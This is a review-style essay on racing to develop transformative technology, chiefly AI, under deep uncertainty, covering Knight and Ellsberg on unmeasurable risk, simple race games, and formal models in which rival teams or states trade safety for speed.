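# Racing for Transformative Technology under Deep Uncertainty

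## What a technology race is and what the racers do not know

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology in which finishing first, or being ahead, brings a large advantage, so each side gains by moving faster. Races matter most when the technology is transformative. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), calls AI transformative if it causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The same measure works for a new weapon or energy source.

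Many models of races for dangerous technology assume a safety-speed trade-off, in which precautions take time or reduce performance, so a side that skimps on them raises its chance of winning. *To regulate or not* (2019), a modelling study of competition in AI, makes this assumption. Rivals may then hurry even though each would prefer that all of them go slowly. Restraint means going slower or more safely than one could, for the sake of a result that all sides prefer. Defection means racing while the other side shows restraint, or breaking an agreement to show restraint.

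States, firms and individuals all race. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach human-level general AI first. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that employees of several leading AI laboratories saw "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. A scientist races when she rushes to publish a result because only the first discoverer gets the credit. These levels overlap, since governments rely on firms to race and firms rely on their employees, but the motives differ. States may fear conquest while scientists fear losing credit, so an explanation that works for states may fail for laboratories.

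### Risk and deep uncertainty

Most later work depends on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A gambler can calculate the chances of a die in advance. A fire insurer has to count past fires instead, but can turn the losses into a fixed cost by pooling many policies. Knight argued that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his case is so nearly unique that he has no similar cases to consult. He still forms an estimate, and acts on both the estimate and his opinion of how good it is.

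Like Knight's manufacturer, the first developer of a transformative technology has no record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities, and may be in a worse position. The builders of the first atomic bomb, for example, had no earlier ones to learn from. Deep uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities and perhaps not the possible outcomes either. Knight briefly allowed for unknown outcomes when he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

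He also had a doubt about his own distinction. When someone faces a single decision and treats it on its own merits, he wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The economist Kenneth Arrow later suspected much the same. If they were right, a racer who does not know the odds would behave like one who has guessed them, and deep uncertainty would need no separate study. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage made this suspicion precise by arguing that a person's bets reveal her degrees of belief, and that an observer can infer probabilities from the bets if they are orderly enough.

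Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no set of probabilities can explain. He asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, all of them red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. He then asked which urn they would draw from if a red ball won $100, and which if a black ball did. Most people chose the urn with the known mix both times. For probabilities to fit both answers, the chance of red in the unknown urn and the chance of black would each have to be below one half, but the two must add up to one. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though he could point to a nearly identical experiment with similar results.

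Ellsberg concluded that the majority act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they don't expect the worst. In a race, this tendency will make someone hurry if their worst outcome is a rival's victory, or slow down if it is a disaster caused by haste.

### Four unknowns

"Uncertainty" in a race can refer to at least four separate things, and they need not have the same effect.

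A side may not know its rival's *capability*, meaning how far along the rival is and how fast it can go. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines computing power, research progress and national income into a single gap between frontrunner and laggard. A side may also not know its rival's *intentions*. A government could count every chip in a rival's data centres and still not know whether the rival plans to use them to develop the technology as fast as it can.

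The *size of the prize* is often just as unclear. Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial superintelligence, a system that would far exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Katzke and Futerman, it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and also undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. If the gains came gradually, rivals could keep up and winning would be worth much less. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage because advocates of racing assume it, but they do not try to show that it would.

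Last, the racers may not know the *size or location of the danger*: how bad it is, at what stage of development it begins and on whom it falls. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% for a side that races. They base the figure on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure is an estimate of Knight's third kind, with no record of past cases behind it. In their model a catastrophe ruins both sides, whereas in *To regulate or not* the side that cut corners may lose only its own winnings. The same paper cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can hardly predict what a technology will do until they have developed it a long way. Racers therefore have few ways to find out whether they should have stopped, other than by developing the technology further.

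### Three games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would then want to leave alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and the concept does not determine which one the players will reach.

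Three simple games recur in arguments about racing. In each, sides A and B choose at the same time whether to restrain or to race. The first number for each outcome is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A should race either way, and so should B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

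**Stag hunt**, also known as the assurance game or trust dilemma

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma only in that racing against a restrained rival brings 2 instead of 4. This makes joint restraint a second equilibrium, because each side does best to restrain if the other does.

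**Deadlock**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here both sides would rather race together than restrain together. They race, and neither regrets it, whatever outsiders may think.

Many disputes about racing are about which of these games the racers are playing. Axios called the position of the AI laboratories a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because all may be safer if they slow down together, while any that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. The difference is that a laboratory that knew its rivals had slowed down would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in a stag hunt.

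Katzke and Futerman think that states racing for superintelligence are in a stag hunt, because the race could bring war, loss of control over the system, or the end of liberal democracy in the winning country. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and reserves the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. In one scenario, a defence minister's preferred outcome is to build autonomous weapons while the rival holds back. Both classifications can be right because they assume different benefits and dangers. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race is the only stable outcome when the sides are close and think that losing control would do them little harm. If they expect more harm, they can be in a stag hunt, and if they expect still more, each will pause whatever the other does.

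Deadlock gets less attention, but it is how the race looks to anyone who believes that the benefits are large and the danger slight. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock, because two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each, while two who both choose the safe option get 1 each. But players who keep choosing the unsafe option also build up a private risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, a safe pair can expect 59 points each, and an unsafe pair can expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair does better once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%. So if one person puts that risk at 5% and another at 25%, they will disagree about whether the race is a dilemma, even if they agree on every other number.

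### When doubt alone starts a race

In the stag hunt, a race can begin even though neither side wants one. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will race. If A restrains, it gets 3 when B restrains and 0 when B races, an average of 3(1 − *p*). If A races, it gets 2 when B restrains and 1 when B races, an average of 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Restraint therefore has the higher average when *p* is below one half. For example, restraint averages 1.8 and racing 1.6 at *p* = 0.4, but at *p* = 0.6 restraint averages 1.2 and racing 1.4.

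The prize and the danger are the same in both cases, and in both B may want joint restraint as much as A does. But A's doubt about B's intention is enough to make A race. B can reason the same way, and may race merely because it expects A to doubt it.

The same doubt does not change A's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is again worth 3 − 3*p*, but racing is worth 4 − 3*p*, so racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*. A would race even if it knew what B would do. In deadlock, racing is worth 3 more than restraint at every value of *p*.

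The threshold of one half is specific to these payoffs. In any stag hunt the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a side gives up by racing against a restrained rival and *b* is what it loses by restraining against a racing one. Katzke and Futerman use the same numbers except for payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint. This makes *a* equal to 8 and raises the threshold to eight ninths, which supports their view that states could cooperate even if they can verify each other's conduct only imperfectly. Another example in the same paper favors building. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers Chinese dominance no better than lost control, so it builds, and would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese development below 10%. The results differ because the penalty for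 being left behind is small in the table, while in the example being left behind is no better than losing control. Their case for cooperation therefore requires the danger from racing to be well above 10%, and most of their paper argues that it is.

Military strategists knew about this kind of threshold before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) defined "critical risk" as the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He argued that stationing poorly protected American missiles in Europe would lower this threshold, because the Soviet Union would fare worse if it waited and the strike came. Weaker signs of an attack would then be enough to make striking first look better. This is one form of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety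 make the other less safe.

All these sums treat *p* as a known number, but under deep uncertainty nobody has such a number. If people are as wary of unknown odds when facing rivals as most of Ellsberg's respondents were with urns, a side whose best guess is 0.4 may act as though it were 0.55, and race. Racing is the cautious choice in this stag hunt because the side that restrains alone gets the worst payoff, 0. If racing could end in a disaster worth −20, caution would favour restraint. The comparison with urns is also limited because a side can talk to its rival.

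Some uncertainty can also discourage racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages states to race, while moderate doubt makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

Almost every technology race involves uncertainty, so its presence is little evidence that it causes racing. One test, based on the games, is to remove the players' doubt about their rivals and see whether they stop racing, as they could in a stag hunt, or continue, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock. Formal models can show that doubt is sufficient for a race under given payoffs, but not that real racers have those payoffs. In experiments and simulated races, researchers can vary what the players know while keeping the prize fixed, but the stakes are far lower than in a real race.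 Psychological studies of fear and of group decisions test whether people respond to doubt as the models require. The history of weapons, science and industry provides cases with real stakes, but ignorance, fear and ambition usually changed together in them, which makes their effects hard to separate. AI developers are the closest case, but their explanations are the hardest to trust, because anyone who has already decided to race has a reason to blame uncertainty about the others.

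## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

In the three games above, each side either restrains or races. A real developer can also do something in between, such as running only half of its planned safety tests. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They designed the model for AI but thought it would also fit other technology races, and several later papers extend it.

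In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

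Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Giving up all precautions always adds exactly 1 to a team's score, but how much this helps depends on *µ*. If *µ* is 10, it closes the gap between two teams only about a fifth of the time. If *µ* is 0.1, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety.

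### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium under ignorance, private information and public information about capability.

Under ignorance, no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more, and the expected gain from the cut is *esε*/*µ*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

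Under private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. A team wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)^(*n*−1), so a weak team loses little by cutting safety. The expected loss from a small cut *ε* is *ε* times this probability. The gain depends on how close together the rivals' scores are. If stronger teams choose more safety, at a rate of *s*′ per unit of capability, then scores are closer together than capabilities by a factor of 1 − *s*′, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), so *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

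Under public information, everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin *Δ* over the runner-up. To overtake a leader who chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff is then *s* − *Δ*, the probability that its AI works, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *es* is greater than *Δ*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity *e* of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

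Averaged over all possible draws of capability, with *µ* at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Ignorance | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In the top row, both teams choose a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, under ignorance. Under private information, the stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5. Under public information, the average margin is 0.5, but margins above 1 add no further safety, so average safety is slightly below 0.5.

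Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that knowledge raises the risk. It does so because teams can cut safety where cutting helps them most. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the strongest possible team under private information chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level that every team chooses under ignorance, and all weaker teams choose less. The weak teams' cuts also put pressure on the strong ones. Teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.6 end up with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, half as far apart as their capabilities, so the stronger team has little room to be safer. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose for the average case, in which it has an even chance of winning and facing the risk from its own shortcuts.

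Either private or public information can be the more dangerous. Private information is dangerous when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As *µ* grows, the chance that all *n* teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/*µ*^*n*, while the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/*µ*, so public information becomes more dangerous than private. Lower enmity shifts the balance back toward private information being more dangerous. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 halves the lead at which a team with public information chooses total safety, from 1 to 0.5, but lowers the capability at which a team with private information does so only from 2 to 1.5. At *µ* = 1.5, private information is more dangerous when enmity is below about 0.85, and public information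 is more dangerous above that.

These differences between private and public information are only two or three percentage points in the table. The advantage of ignorance is large with two teams but shrinks to five percentage points with five teams and high enmity.

The ignorance in this model is also much milder than deep uncertainty. The teams know *µ*, how much each other's victory would hurt, and exactly how much danger a given shortcut adds, so they face what Knight called risk. Armstrong and colleagues defend the case by saying that AI researchers know their own resources but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. That is a fair description, but such researchers would not know *µ* either.

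Enmity is easier to change than knowledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The winner then keeps less, so losing hurts less, and safety changes as if enmity had fallen. If firms pledge half of the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader with a margin of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. The pledge works only if all firms sign and the winner pays, and Bova and colleagues concede that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

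### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes gets there first. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) adds luck to a race between two states. If *d* is one state's lead in performance, meaning capability minus safety, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead results in victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 50% of the time at *m* = 0, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

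Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, however decisive the race is. In both cases, unless the risk is zero, it rises with decisiveness, because rivals benefit from cutting corners on safety only if doing so is likely to win them the race.

With public information, states compete less if they discover a wide gap but cut safety sharply if they discover a narrow one. Which effect is stronger depends on *m*. In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above 6. The original formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases at these values, so the difference in the simulation comes from luck.

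Decisiveness, *m*, matters so much because it determines how far a cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning. If two states are equal and know it, a small cut of size *ε* raises a state's chance by *mε*/4, so a cut of 0.01 adds five percentage points at *m* = 20 but only one at *m* = 4. As *m* falls and luck plays a larger part, both states quickly lose their reason to cut safety. Under private information, the danger comes mostly from weak states that happen to win. A moderate fall in *m* barely changes their prospects, so they become safer more slowly.

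Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. Both sides may run dangerous tests during the race, in which case each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In the ignorant case with *µ* at 1.5, enmity at 1 and unlimited decisiveness, the risk under their formula is 25% if only the winner's safety matters and 62.5% if both sides' safety matters equally.

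They illustrate the four combinations of knowledge and distance with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Sputnik, the first satellite, showed in October 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the repeatedly delayed American programme. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states can see that they would not catch up with the nuclear powers, and they accept civilian technology instead. South Africa stored its first bomb in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to secrecy. They also write that South Africa's rivals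 did not know how far behind they were, which is hard to reconcile with a small gap. Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily on the bomb. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so decisiveness alone can't explain the change. Because the four cases were chosen to fit the model, they show that its mechanisms are plausible but don't test it.

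### Ignorance, error and openness

The model leaves out the possibility that a state has the wrong odds for its rival's capability, as the United States did in the missile race. In the private-information case, a state doesn't know its rival's capability but has the right odds for it. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that missiles were coming off the production line like sausages. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

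Overestimating a rival makes a leader less safe, while ignorance shared by both sides makes them safer. Suppose that enmity is 1 and a leader is 0.8 ahead. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If it believes that it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%, although it would have won without the extra speed. The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb is the best-known error of this kind. When a side that is behind overestimates its rival, the effect on safety can be the reverse, because that side may decide that it can't catch up and stop trying.

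Disclosure makes a race safer if it corrects an overestimate or reveals a wide gap, but more dangerous if it reveals a close race that nobody had noticed, particularly when small leads are decisive. The finding that information raises risk is therefore not a general argument for secrecy.

The outcome also depends on what rivals disclose. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that immediately publish all their findings about capability. They slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are level are in the worst possible position, because either can still pull ahead by cutting safety. Knowing that a rival is level therefore has a very different effect from having all of the rival's findings.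 Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and that publication also helps foreign competitors.

### How many competitors

Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams always raise the risk under ignorance and under public information. Under ignorance, this is because a team's own shortcuts can harm it only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field. Under private information, the effect reverses at high *µ*, because a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

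*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result by changing the assumption about where the danger comes from. It assumes that all the players end up with a working product, and that a catastrophe strikes everyone if any of them crosses an unknown threshold of recklessness. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the most reckless player. A more careful player is no safer and is less likely to win, so in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player who values victory most.

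In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two competitors, as long as no player would accept a 50-50 gamble between victory and catastrophe. Adding rivals doesn't reduce the harm each player would suffer in a catastrophe, but it makes a small increase in recklessness less likely to win the contest. In his numerical example, when better technology gives a moderate advantage, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% with two players and 4.5% with five. When the advantage is ten times as strong, the chances rise to 42% and 32%, even though in both cases players would lose ten times as much from a catastrophe as they would gain from victory.

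*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about having more competitors than Polborn's earlier work did. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and development becomes both faster and more dangerous.

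They also found a critical number of firms, above which the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, for example, that AGI brings a 30% chance of a disaster worth −4 to each firm, and otherwise a prize of 1 for the winner. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI expects −1.2. If joining adds no danger and gives it an even chance of winning, it expects −0.85 by joining. So it joins, although both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI.

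Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they increase the danger only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With fewer firms, more resources can make AGI safer because the firms use some of them for precautions. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many.

Gan tried to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition itself. In his example, three laboratories race through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Removing competition closes between 44% and 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is (Gan averages over the order in which he removes the causes). The rest of the gap arises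 because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calibrated the competition so that the laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. His calculation divides an assumed race into its causes, so it is not evidence that laboratories race that hard.

Given these differences, the models don't support a general rule about the number of competitors. Polborn's assumption that rival products exist side by side suits today's AI industry better than the assumption of a single winner, and the assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits an industry short of chips and researchers.

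### A moratorium out of self-interest

In the original model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. Roussel and colleagues dropped this limit in their model of two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be any size. The result becomes less predictable as the parameter *σ* grows, so a higher *σ* acts like lower decisiveness.

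Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, but 15% of its victories end in catastrophe. Whether that is a good bargain depends on *C*, and the appendix to the paper contains the formulas for the thresholds. For equal states they give:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Unpredictability *σ* | Pauses if the rival pauses when *C* is above | Pauses even if the rival races when *C* is above |
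|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in a stag hunt when *C* is between the two thresholds, which are 1.6 and 8.9 in the top row. A smaller prize or a less predictable contest lowers both thresholds.

When one state is ahead, it can choose to pause while the other races. With a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It implies that a leader's restraint may not spread to its rival.

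They describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Their formulas don't quite support this reading, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one. Even when both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and without danger. Luck in the contest lowers the thresholds, which agrees with the result on decisiveness by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A mutual pause in the model is also more attractive than a real moratorium, under which both sides might go without the technology for decades.

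The argument that states could soon prefer a moratorium depends on how large a value their leaders assign to *C*. Roussel and colleagues infer that this value is rising, based on open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

In another model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even an enormous danger doesn't slow the race, because the cost of a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. The cost cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever deploys first. In the moratorium model, a state that races adds danger of its own, so the cost still affects its decision. The risk of catastrophe can therefore deter a government that thinks its own haste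 adds to the danger, but not one that thinks its rival will build the technology just as dangerously.

### Testing the assumptions

The teams in the original model choose only once, as do the states in the two models that build on it, so they can't respond to what they see, punish a rival that breaks an agreement, or reward one that keeps it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in a longer race, the knowledge that leads evenly matched states to cut safety could also help them enforce a joint limit. Other models let the racers adjust as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose their speed at every date.

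The safety-speed trade-off is also fixed. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, for strong and weak teams alike, however many precautions a team has already taken. In practice the first precautions may reduce performance only slightly, and some, such as making a system more reliable, may improve it. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an earlier model with a more flexible trade-off in which states chose higher levels of safety. They add that uncertainty about whether safety research works would make a cautious state invest less in it, which increases the danger.

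A slower race may not be safer. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of having a powerful one in use. The second danger accumulates every month, and a slower race means more months at each level of capability. Delay lowers the total danger only if safety research advances fast enough in the extra time. If it doesn't advance at all, delay can increase the danger.

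The assumption of correct beliefs is the furthest from deep uncertainty, because in all these models the players know the odds of disaster for each choice. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly would have stopped it if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists were using the right model. Physicists sometimes used the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

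The players in Polborn's model agree on the odds of catastrophe and differ only in how much they want to win. If they disagreed about the odds instead, by the same reasoning the most optimistic player would determine how reckless everyone is. Optimists are common where people have no record of past disasters to learn from. Because the lowest of many estimates of the odds tends to be lower than the lowest of two, more competitors could raise the danger even in a model where they reduce it when beliefs are shared.

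## Models of races that unfold over time

Real racers can watch each other, change pace or quit, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Economists began to model such races around 1980, in studies of firms competing for a patent. Those models leave out the risk of disaster, but they explain why rivals together spend too much and why a wide gap between them slows both down.

### Patent races

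Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, treated discovery as a random event whose rate depends on how much a firm spends on research. If a firm's research gives it a success rate of 0.5 a year, its chance of making the discovery tomorrow is 0.5/365, however long it has been trying. The first firm to succeed gets the whole reward. Loury's firms pay for their research once, at the start, whereas firms in Lee and Wilde's (1980) *Market structure and innovation* pay for as long as the race lasts.

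In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm with success rate *h* has an expected profit of (*hV* − *c*(*h*))/(*r* + *H*), where *V* is the value of the prize, *c*(*h*) is the yearly cost of that success rate, *r* is the discount rate and *H* is the sum of all the firms' success rates. A firm that speeds up raises its own chance of winning, partly by lowering its rivals' chances. It ignores this loss to its rivals, so competing firms spend more than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

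For example, suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10% and the yearly cost is 50*h*². Two firms maximising their joint profit would each choose a success rate of 0.27 and spend about 4 a year. If they compete, each chooses 0.70 and spends 24. The discovery then arrives after about nine months on average instead of 22, but each firm's expected profit falls from 36 to 30. The public may still gain from the faster pace if the discovery is worth more to other people than to the winner.

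A third firm would raise each firm's success rate to 0.81, because more rivals shorten the race and so reduce the total cost of a fast pace. In Loury's version, firms spend less when they face more rivals, because they pay in advance for a smaller chance of winning. The effect of competition on each firm's effort therefore depends on when the firm has to pay. Firms also have less reason to hurry if the loser gets a positive payoff, as in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012), where a loser can imitate the winner because patents give the winner only imperfect protection. Lower enmity has a similar effect in the models of dangerous races.

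In these models, a firm can't be ahead before the discovery arrives. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole changed this in 1983 by dividing research into stages and letting firms see each other's progress. If the leader can see and respond to everything the laggard does, even a small lead can make the laggard drop out. If the laggard can leap ahead by luck, or before the leader notices, both keep competing. In 1985, Harris and Vickers found that the laggard can similarly drop out in a race without luck. In 1987 they added luck and found that the leader tries harder than the laggard, and that both try harder as the gap closes.

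The example above shows this pattern if the discovery takes two steps. When both firms have one step left, each spends 24 a year, as before. When one firm has one step left and the other has two, the leader spends 11 and the laggard 3. The laggard spends little because a success would only bring it level with the leader, with an expensive contest still to come. The leader can spend less because the laggard is spending less.

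### Wait, deploy or gamble

In a patent race, a laggard that becomes discouraged and cuts back saves money. In a race for a dangerous technology, cutting back might also prevent a disaster for both sides, but the laggard might take a desperate risk instead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worked out when each happens.

Their model has two rival states and three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of rising to the next level. It also decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both sides. A weaker version, which it understands better, is safer. At the third level of knowledge, no danger of disaster remains. Unlike in a model with a single choice, a state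 can therefore gain by waiting, because it may learn to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first. Victory is worth 0, a disaster −1 to each side and defeat −*e*, where *e* is again enmity.

Suppose that a leader is at the second level, a laggard is at the first, and both learn very slowly. Each attempt to deploy has a 20% chance of settling the race. The leader uses its safer version, which causes a disaster in 1% of attempts, while the laggard's version causes a disaster in 11%. If the laggard stays out, the race ends in disaster 5% of the time, and otherwise the laggard loses. If it joins in, it wins 22.5% of the time, but the risk of disaster rises to 30%. The laggard does better by joining if enmity is above about 0.53, so it joins at an enmity of 0.7, for example. If it then catches up with the leader, it can use the safer version too, and the risk falls back to 5%.

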